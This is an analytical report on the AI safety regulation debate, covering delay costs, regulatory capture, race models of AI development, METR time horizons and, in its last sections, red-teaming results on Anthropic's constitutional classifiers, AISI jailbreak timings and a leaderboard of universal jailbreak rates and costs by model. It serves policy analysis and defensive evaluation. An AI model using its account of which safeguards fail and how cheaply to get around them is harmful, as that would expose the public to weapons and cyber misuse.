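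This is a serious argument, which economists would call an argument from opportunity cost, the value of what people give up by choosing something else. For example, suppose AI would save 100,000 lives a year and a slowdown would delay this by six months. The delay would result in 50,000 deaths that AI would have prevented. Now suppose the slowdown also lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill 50 million people. Lowering that chance by 0.1 percentage points would save 50,000 lives on average (a thousandth of 50 million), which would offset the deaths from the delay. If the slowdown lowers the chance by more than that, it would save more lives on average than it loses.

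Nobody knows the real numbers, so the calculation can't settle the dispute. But it does show what is wrong with Andreessen's use of the word "murder". He counts the deaths caused by delaying a technology but not those caused by releasing it before the safeguards are ready.

The calculation also assumes that a six-month delay to a model delays its benefits by six months. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a hospital that takes three years to buy an AI system is waiting for its own lawyers, doctors and IT department, not for a better model. Delaying next year's model would do its patients very little harm, because the hospital hasn't finished adopting last year's. A critic of safeguards who makes both the second claim, that AI spreads slowly, and the third, that every month of delay is deadly, therefore has to explain how they fit together.

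Sometimes the model is the bottleneck. A patient who asks a chatbot about a strange rash can benefit from a better model on the day it comes out. A drug company might find a new drug sooner with a better model, although it would still need years of clinical trials. And many safeguards, such as classifiers, don't delay the patient's access to the model.

One could test the claim by comparing hospitals or companies that got the same model at different times. If those that got it six months late fell behind in treatment or output and stayed behind for about as long, the benefits lost to delay would be real and measurable. If nobody could tell the early ones from the late ones two years later, short delays would do little harm.

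### Warnings serve the companies that issue them

Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, for example by asking for rules that rivals can't afford to follow. A $20 million compliance program costs a company with $50 billion in revenue only 0.04% of that revenue, but it could bankrupt a startup. A big company might therefore exaggerate the dangers of its own product to get such a rule.

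Vance suspects something like this. He said he felt "a little bit weird" about so many AI companies begging for regulation, which seemed to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse". IANS noted that he didn't explain what he thought the companies hoped to gain. Vance also criticized AI developers for demanding global governance while continuing to build advanced systems, according to Times of Oman's *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026). When Anthropic and OpenAI asked for rules again in December, Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested they might want to "cement their market position and block new competitors".

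The companies' behavior gives the critics some support. Sacks pointed out that Amodei and other AI leaders set the pace of development themselves, so they could agree not to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A few days after the heads of the leading companies endorsed pacing, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* observed that none of them had named a model that would be delayed as a result.

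This is suspicious, but it doesn't show whether a company is cynical or sincere. A company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to its rivals, so even one that believed all its own warnings would have good reason to ask, as a cynical company would, for a rule that binds everyone.

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues instead that AI companies profit from fear of AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The 'AI Fear Arbitrage'*, summarizes her *New York Times* essay of December 5. A rumor had spread that unreleased AI research had broken RSA, a form of encryption that protects much of online banking. Anthropic said nothing until that evening, when it published the research paper, which showed that the rumor was false. In the meantime, Amodei had called for more regulation and Anthropic's share price had jumped.

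One day's share price is weak evidence of a motive. The worry about encryption also turned out to have some basis. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reports that unreleased models had found real weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though none that immediately threatened the public.

*David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks also suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". He and others in Silicon Valley said that Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that support government controls. *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) reports that Coxon has said he acted on his own. Even if Sacks were right, this wouldn't be regulatory capture, because a nonprofit that sells no AI models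 has no rivals to shut out. More than 1,000 AI researchers also signed a statement endorsing a coordinated slowdown, according to Romoser and colleagues. A signatory with shares in Anthropic might profit from tough rules, but one at a university probably wouldn't.

The charge that AI companies warn of danger to win rules that favor them is a reason to examine the details of any rule a company proposes, but it doesn't show that the warnings are false. Anthropic's proposed thresholds would exempt most startups, which counts against the charge, although the objection about compliance costs still applies to startups that outgrow the exemption. Preemption, which OpenAI supports, would save it money whether or not its warnings are true.

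If the companies are mainly after an advantage, they are likely to support rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves and oppose the rest. A company could provide good evidence that this isn't its main aim by backing strict liability for its own models, or by holding back a lucrative model for safety reasons while its competitors released theirs.

### Governments would regulate badly

Someone can accept the fifth claim without thinking that AI is safe. Daniel Castro of the think tank Center for Data Innovation calls the concerns about AI and cybersecurity "legitimate" in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*. He wrote it in May 2026, after Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release, much as medicines are.

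Castro has several objections to pre-release approval. Developers often build a model in months, but the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review the safety of a new aircraft. Foreign companies would keep releasing open-weight models that attackers could download. Approval would also give politicians leverage over companies they dislike. Castro thinks Anthropic's recent dispute with the Department of War would have looked very different if the government could easily have held up all the company's commercial releases. He also compares AI models to speech and publishing, where the United States punishes fraud and defamation afterward but has long rejected requiring government approval in advance.

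The objection about politics is the most convincing of these. The aviation figure is a worst case, since the recent federal designs would mostly cause much shorter delays. The comparison with speech works well for a chatbot that writes an essay, but less well for an agent that can break into a company's servers. Foreign open-weight models weaken any American rule against misuse, but not a rule meant to stop an American company from losing control of its own agents.

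Aviation also routinely requires approval in advance, but only as one layer of protection. Lawfare points out that separate rules cover pilots, maintenance and passengers. But regulators know a great deal about why airplanes crash, and critics think comparable knowledge is missing for AI. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) accepts that AI is risky, as electricity and teenage drivers are. The hard part is determining where the risk arises and whether a particular rule addresses it there.

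*AI Regulation is Unsafe*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more generally that governments are "poor stewards" of AI risk because they tend to protect small, well-organized groups at everyone else's expense. According to the post, a few sensible rules will therefore come with many costly ones. The post also says that no government would seriously consider regulating the danger of AI acting against human interests, which now looks wrong given the bills before Congress.

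Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries more about government abuse than government ignorance. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026), he argues that the government's power to punish AI companies "faces few clear limits", which puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. This concern supports a different conclusion from Castro's, because if ARI is right that the administration already blocks releases on unspecified criteria, the power exists without a law, and a law could limit it. ARI's and Anthropic's designs both include such limits. Castro also worries that officials could impose conditions through government contracts instead of formal rules.

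The critics propose alternatives. Castro would give CAISI, the federal testing center, more money to evaluate frontier models with their developers, and would fix the insecure software that attackers already exploit without AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers product liability to an approval system, and that strict liability rules take effect in Europe on December 9, 2026. Under liability, officials don't have to predict which models are dangerous. But courts still have to determine what caused the harm, and no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

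More testing by CAISI would also help settle whether governments know enough. If its staff repeatedly found serious dangers that developers had missed, and later events confirmed them, the claim that governments know too little would look wrong. If users kept finding dangers that CAISI had missed within a week of release, Castro would have a stronger case against giving it a veto. The fear of abuse would take longer to answer, because an agency would first have to block releases under presidents of both parties, for reasons that courts upheld, and treat a president's friends at least as strictly as his critics.

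## What models of competition and delay predict

If governments regulate badly, one alternative is to leave safety to the companies. Whether that would work depends on how much a careful company loses to a careless one. Researchers study this with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their models of AI development are very simple, but they help show when safety conflicts with speed.

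### A race to be first

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and some maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

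A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The larger the maximum µ, the less a team can improve its chance of winning by dropping precautions. If µ is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains one point, but capabilities can differ by as much as ten. If µ is 0.1, capabilities differ so little that almost any team can win by being reckless enough.

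Suppose there are n teams and nobody knows how capable anyone is, including themselves. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, because research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. They looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, rather than losing to an equally careful rival, is worth s × e to it, so the cut gains it εse/µ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and then the cut only makes its AI more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

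s = µ/(en).

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses full safety.

When two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50% and each team has a 25% chance of winning safely. Both would do better if both chose full safety, because each would then have a 50% chance of winning safely. But one team could then cut its safety to 0.9, which would raise its chance of winning to 59.5% and its chance of winning safely to about 54%. The other team would then have a reason to cut too, and both would keep cutting until they reached 0.5. They would stop there because a team that went on alone to 0.4 would lower its chance of winning safely from 25% to 23.8%.

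A rule that made both teams choose full safety would leave both better off, and neither would lose its place in the race, because the rule would slow both equally. So even a sincere company might ask for regulation while it keeps racing.

The formula is also consistent with the view that safety and speed are compatible, because every team chooses full safety without being told to if µ is at least e × n. For two teams with an enmity of 1, µ would have to be at least 2.

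### More teams, more hostility, more information

Armstrong and colleagues also solved their race model for teams that know only their own capability, x, and for teams that know everyone's. In the second case, the outcome depends on the leader's advantage over the runner-up, Δ.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), or 0 if µ ≥ en |
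| Its own capability | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if µ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)^n/((n + 1)µ^n) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e; otherwise the same plus (µ − e)^(n + 1)/(e(n + 1)µ^n) |

The formula Δ/e comes from the runner-up's choice. If the leader picks safety s, the runner-up can narrowly overtake it by picking s − Δ. The runner-up gains from this only if its payoff from winning, s − Δ, is greater than its payoff from letting the leader win, (1 − e)s, which is true when s is above Δ/e. So a leader who is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival (e = 1) can choose a safety level of at most 0.3 without giving the rival a reason to overtake.

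With µ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More hostility between teams never makes the race safer, and adding teams rarely does. Adding teams can make it safer when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. For example, when the importance of capability (µ) is 4 and hostility (e) is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

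Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rival groups merge, share technology or agree on common aims. This is in tension with the complaint that safety rules protect big companies from new competitors. Having fewer competitors would be bad for customers, but in most versions of this race it means less risk. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds profit sharing to the same race. A team that gets part of the winner's profits has less to lose by coming second, so sharing should have much the same effect as lower enmity.

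Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team that knows it is weak, or only just ahead, has a reason to take more risk. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the model's other parameters. With two teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both know both capabilities.

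This is only a weak argument against laws that require AI companies to disclose information. The harmful information is how capable a company's rivals are. A published safety policy needn't reveal that, and a confidential report to a regulator wouldn't reveal it to rivals. A later model also qualifies the result. *Information in risky technology races* concludes that public knowledge of capabilities seems to help, at least while a technology is young and its prospects are uncertain. The post also cautions against relying too much on any one model, including its own.

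*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence on whether real people behave like these teams. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. People who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often, and people who were ahead chose it less often. Participants were also more likely to choose it after their opponent had. Their general taste for risk mattered less. These patterns come from exploratory analyses, which are more likely than planned ones to turn up a coincidence. The participants also had much less at stake than a company would.

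A state that falls behind a rival doesn't always take the risk of using unsafe technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that decide whether to use a technology before they have learned to control its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state isn't very capable, the lagging state holds off unless it catches up. This restraint is less dependable between bitter enemies.

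### When a cheaper safeguard buys more speed

In the race model, a given level of safety always slows development by the same amount. Even a breakthrough that reduced this delay may not reduce the risk.

Robert Trager and four co-authors built a model of this problem, the safety-performance tradeoff model, which Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains. In the model, each level of safety has a maximum performance that a company can reach, and the company can get more performance by accepting more risk. A breakthrough lets the company reach the same performance with less risk or a higher performance at the same risk, and competition gives it a reason to choose higher performance.

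Suppose a company's AI agent has a 2% chance of wrecking a customer's files in a year, and a new monitoring program cuts this to 1%. The company could keep the lower risk, or it could let the agent work on more files with less supervision until the chance is back at 2%. The second choice makes the agent much more useful but leaves the customer's files no safer than before, even though the monitoring program works.

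Economists call this risk compensation. According to Modeling Cooperation, it usually cancels only part of the benefit of seat belts and bicycle helmets. In AI, it can cancel the whole benefit because companies are competing. Safety training may already have a similar effect. It makes a model more reliable, which may make its developer comfortable releasing a more capable one.

The exception is a company at its performance boundary, the point where any further performance is prohibitively expensive. It can't improve performance by taking more risk, so a better safeguard makes its products safer. Companies that care little about safety are likely to be at this boundary already, so, counterintuitively, a small improvement in safeguards may do the most good there. A moderately careful company has room to speed up and may respond to a small improvement by doing so, which means only a large improvement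 is guaranteed to make its products safer.

A breakthrough could even increase the total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires restrictive assumptions. The model also omits that a safeguard might help researchers push the boundary itself outward. Even a reckless company could then use some of the benefit to improve performance.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) applies a similar tradeoff to budgets. In its model, developers divide spending between safety, which sets the chance of disaster, and performance, which sets how well they compete. The paper studies how the price of computing power changes that division. A government that subsidizes computing power therefore can't assume that developers will spend the savings on safety.

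Safeguards can speed up development, but companies may gain that speed by giving up safety. If a law requires a particular safeguard, a company can install it and then take more risk elsewhere. A law that limits the risk itself, as the House's Frontier Act tries to do, is harder to get around in this way, but officials then have to measure the risk.

### Why rules arrive late

David Collingridge described a dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can tell what effects it will have. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

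The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology's risks are hard to foresee early on, and the technology is hard to change later. Anthropic's early doubts about binding rules came from the first problem, and open-weight models are an extreme case of the second because nobody can recall them. The dilemma doesn't settle whether governments should act early or late, but it is a reason to prefer choices that are easy to reverse, such as offering a model through an app, where the company can withdraw it within a day.

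A related difficulty is that technology changes faster than law, which is known as the pacing problem. (Amodei uses "pacing" in a different sense, although slowing AI down would be one way to reduce this problem.) Its size depends on how fast AI improves, and the most widely cited measure of that comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works. AI is usually several times faster than the professionals.

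On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon, the length of the tasks models can do, now doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continues, the horizon would grow about tenfold (3.3 doublings) during the 12 months it might take to write and pass a law, and about a hundredfold in 24 months. If legislators start work when models can do eight-hour tasks, a law that takes 12 months would apply to models that can do tasks of about 80 hours, or two weeks of full-time work. During a 30-day review before release, the horizon would grow by only about 21%.

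By the same arithmetic, the gap would shrink if legislators took six months instead of 12, or if the doubling time rose to 7.2 months. With either change alone, the horizon would grow about 3.2 times while they worked. The case for slowing AI therefore depends partly on whether governments could become faster instead.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon of any one model. METR (2026) estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the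 3.6-month doubling time were off by 10%, the horizon would grow by a factor of between 8 and 13 over 12 months.

A change in the trend would matter more. METR's earlier long-run estimate was that time horizons doubled every six to seven months. At seven months, a law that took 12 months would apply to models with a horizon only 3.3 times longer. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post from early 2026, predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figure still implies growth of about tenfold a year.

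Equal multiples of an AI's time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This is mostly a reason for caution about older progress, because difficulty rises little with task length between 2 and 30 minutes.

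A more serious objection is that ordinary work is messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and the gap was growing. METR's own report also supports this objection. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), METR asked models to design AI evaluations for its own research, and none of the designs was good enough.

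For safety, though, it matters which tasks are lagging. Success at breaking into a server is easy to check, as is success on most of METR's tasks. So Naam's comparison is probably less reassuring about cyberattacks than about AI taking over research.

Even a perfectly measured horizon wouldn't measure risk. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart doesn't show the likelihood of an AI takeover or how many jobs AI could displace. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen and using it, so we can infer little about growing a virus from a software horizon. Some very short tasks are dangerous, such as answering one well-chosen question about a pathogen, while cleaning up a company's old code can take weeks and be harmless. A 50% success rate is also useless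 to a hospital that needs 98%, but enough for an attacker who can try again.

A horizon ten times longer means that a law will apply to models quite unlike the ones its drafters studied, but it doesn't mean ten times the danger. The mismatch is a bigger problem for a law that names a particular test or sets a threshold for training operations than for one that sets a general duty of care.

### What the models leave out

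In the race model, precautions can make a team fall behind, but the model doesn't include how many months the precautions take or what the public loses by waiting for AI. So it can't be used to judge whether a given safeguard is worth the delay.

The model also has no government. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong post about the model, proposed adding a regulator. Another point in the discussion was that teams may need some kinds of safety just to make an AI that works in the real world.

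Reputation would work in a similar way. In the race model, safety always lowers a team's score, whereas the race-to-the-top argument is that customers and recruits reward it. If those rewards offset half of the score a team loses to safety, the effect would be the same as doubling µ from 1 to 2, and the chance of disaster with two teams would fall from 50% to zero. The race model and the race-to-the-top argument are therefore compatible, and the disagreement is about how much of the lost score a good reputation offsets.

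The models also leave out liability. In the race model, a disaster leaves every team with nothing, and no team counts the harm to anyone outside the race. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead assumes that developers who skip safety move faster but bear the risk themselves. Neither assumption fits a pathogen, which would mostly hurt people outside the race. If the law made a team that caused a disaster pay damages worth a quarter of what success would have earned, each team in the two-team case would choose a safety level of 0.7 instead of 0.5, with everything else the same. If the damages equaled the full value of success, both would choose complete safety. Both results depend on the teams being able to pay the damages.

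These models also assume that a developer chooses the safeguards that provide the most safety for the least burden. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* questions this assumption. A real company might adopt a burdensome safeguard because of recent news coverage and ignore an easier one because no one has time to implement it. In that case, making safeguards less burdensome would have smaller effects, good or bad, than the models imply.

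Finally, no team in the race can check what its rivals are doing. If both teams in the two-team case promised full safety, a cheat would do best by cutting safety to about 0.82, which would raise its chance of winning safely from 50% to 54%. An inspector who caught and disqualified cheats one time in ten would remove this small temptation. Real inspectors would have a harder job because they would first have to work out how safe a company's model is.

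## Controlled tests of technical safeguards: how well they hold and what they cost

In red teaming, researchers pay people or write software to try to make a model do what its safeguards should prevent. They record how often the attacks work and how long they take. The same tests can measure part of the safety tax, including the extra computing power a safeguard uses and the number of harmless requests it blocks.

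### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic has published detailed tests of the classifiers it built to keep its Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the training starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary English. The rules allow a model to explain high-school chemistry, for example, but not to help someone purify restricted chemicals. A version of the model trained only to be helpful then writes requests and answers that fit each rule. Software translates and rewords them and adds known jailbreak styles, so the classifiers see many versions of the same request. The training also includes harmless requests, to teach the classifiers what to let through. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can add a rule and generate new training data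 instead of waiting to collect real attacks.

The finished system has two classifiers. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the model's answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway if the full answer looks likely to be harmful.

Anthropic tested a prototype safeguard by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets a model to answer nearly all the forbidden questions on a subject. Sharma and colleagues worry most about universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't easily tell which answers are wrong. The 183 active participants had to get answers to ten questions. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417 hours) and submitted 113 reports. None of the reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

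The prototype was much too strict to sell, though, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website.

Anthropic then built a version that needed less computation and covered only chemical weapons, and tested it with software instead of people. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the same research, gives the results for 10,000 computer-written jailbreak attempts. Of these, 86% succeeded against a Claude model with safety training but no classifiers, and 4.4% succeeded when the classifiers were added. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

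The refusal figure is uncertain because it comes from 5,000 conversations, so the rise amounts to about 19 refusals, which Anthropic says was not statistically significant. The figure also depends on how much the rules cover. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same improvements to rules about all four kinds of weapon, the system wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. Refusals also rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on ordinary ones, so the safeguard affects some users more than others.

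For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a model guarded by classifiers. The challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all of them in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimated that the 339 participants who passed at least one question spent a total of 3,700 hours on the challenge.

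### A cheaper version a year later

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic improved the system. Anthropic first built a classifier that reads each answer alongside the request that prompted it, because some answers look harmless on their own. This cut the rate of serious failures by more than half but used 50% more computing power. Anthropic then put a small classifier that needs little computing power in front of a larger one, so that only suspicious exchanges, about 10% of traffic, reached the larger one.

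The last step replaced the smaller classifier with a probe, a simple formula that estimates whether an exchange is harmful. The probe adds almost no computation because it uses intermediate numbers the model already computes while writing its answer. It passes about 5.5% of traffic on to the larger classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the four designs. They count an attack as a high-risk failure if it gets usefully detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions.

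| Design | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | High-risk failures per million attempts | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate checks on request and answer | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

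Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final design adds about 1% to the computing needed for traffic to Claude Opus 4. This fits the table, since 3.5% of the original classifiers' 23.7% is 0.8%. If a company spent $100 million a year running a model, the 2025 classifiers would add $23.7 million and the 2026 ones about $1 million.

Refusals improved by less than the 87% drop that Anthropic reports, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The first figure was an increase of 0.38 percentage points in one small sample of conversations, for classifiers that covered only chemical weapons, while the second is the share of all queries that the final design would have refused during a month of real traffic. In the table, where the comparison is closer, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%.

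Out of a million harmless requests, the prototype would have blocked roughly 440,000. The 2025 version would have blocked about 3,800 by its headline figure, or 17,400 with the rules that covered all four kinds of weapon. The 2026 version would block about 500, while the earlier design in the same comparison would block 730. These are slight overestimates for the designs in the table, since a few of the blocked requests would have been real attempts to make weapons. At the 2026 rate, a service handling a billion requests a day would still block 500,000 of them, but most users would never notice the classifiers.

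The evidence on robustness is weaker than the evidence on compute use. Testers found one high-risk failure in about 198,000 attempts against the final design, over an estimated 1,736 hours. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the earlier design. At that earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 failures on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The final design is therefore probably harder to beat, but this test doesn't rule out that it is only as robust as the earlier one. Even that would be a good result, because the final design uses a twenty-eighth of the compute.

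No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final design. But experts outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for the design with two classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated method of finding universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. AISI is a government body that tests frontier models, often in cooperation with the companies that make them.

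A successful jailbreak may also leave the attacker with a less capable model. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a hard multiple-choice science exam. Under two attacks of the kind that had beaten the earlier classifiers, it scored 32.3% and 49%, compared with 25% for guessing. The gap between those two scores worries Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that someone could find another attack that reduces the model's capability less.

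### Why 4.4% can become 89%

An attacker can try again after a failure. If each attempt has a 4.4% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that 50 attempts all fail is 0.956^50, or about 10.5%. The attacker therefore has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. With 100 attempts, the chance is about 99%.

Real attempts are not independent. If a classifier blocks a prompt once, it will probably block the same prompt again, and it may block similar ones for the same reason. Suppose 4.4% of jailbreak methods always work and the rest never do. Someone who tries one method 50 times then has a 4.4% chance of success, the same as if they had tried it once. But skilled attackers learn from each failure, so their fiftieth attempt may be much better than their first. A company that sees 50 blocked requests about nerve agents from one account can also close the account.

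A single success also helps an attacker less than it sounds, because one answer is only one step of a long project. In Anthropic's public challenge, 339 participants averaged almost 900 chats each. If every chat had an independent 4.4% chance of getting an answer, the eight answers needed to finish would take about 180 chats on average, and nearly everybody would have finished, but only four people did. This is a rough check, because the challenge used different questions and grading from the automated test, but it suggests that the 89% figure greatly overstates what an ordinary attacker can achieve.

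Sharma and colleagues make a similar point with a simple model of a multi-step project. Their best red teamer got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so the model gives an attacker a 60% chance of a full answer at each of ten independent steps. Such an attacker would get full answers to all ten only 0.6% of the time. But this calculation also unrealistically assumes independence, this time in the defender's favor. A real attacker could also fill some of the gaps from a textbook.

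### How long an expert needs

How long an expert takes to break a safeguard is often a better measure of its strength than the success rate, because it is closer to the effort an attacker needs. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the older system, using a publicly known weakness. Finding one in the newer system took more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by then.

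AISI's experts needed seven hours, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. That is a long time for someone who is merely curious, but a criminal group that can hire such an expert could finish in a day.

The progress was also uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) puts the time needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content. Companies have put most of their effort into biology, and a classifier trained on biological weapons does not stop fraud. Requests are also easier to block in a subject with few innocent uses. A developer who wanted equally strong protection everywhere would probably have to accept many more false refusals.

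Cyberattacks are an important example because attackers and defenders often make the same requests. In spring 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that bypassed the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking how well the final version worked.

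### The difference between companies

In the summer of 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI compared safeguards across providers in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers assembled 67 components of known jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them into complete attacks. Software chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red teamer chose another 500. The attacks were tried on requests for help in five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one field.

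| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, as were nearly half of those on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The true shares may be higher, because when Timm and colleagues checked their automated grader against human judgments, it had missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks but wrongly counted only 2.3% of failed attacks as jailbreaks.

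These results suggest that companies can build frontier models without the weaknesses found in Grok and Gemini. Timm and colleagues say that methods already public and in use at other companies could have prevented them. If those methods had about the same overhead at SpaceXAI and Google as Anthropic's classifiers had at Anthropic, they would require around 1% more computing power and cause a small number of false refusals. None of these studies measures the time engineers would need to build and test the safeguards.

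A would-be bomber who can't get help from Claude can try Grok, so one company's spending on safeguards protects the public much less if a rival's model is nearly as capable and costs $58 to break. Because attackers can choose the weakest model that is good enough, the existence of such a model is a stronger argument for a legal minimum than the industry's average level of security.

The zeros in the table also need careful reading because Timm and colleagues used only fixed attacks, which a tester writes in advance and doesn't adjust to the model's replies. Adaptive attacks work better against strong defenses but cost more to run, so the researchers left them for a later edition. They found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.5, the model whose cyber safeguards AISI had beaten in six hours about two months earlier. OpenAI's updates may have corrected the weakness, or the fixed attacks may have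 missed what an expert could find by hand.

### What the tests can't show about determined attackers

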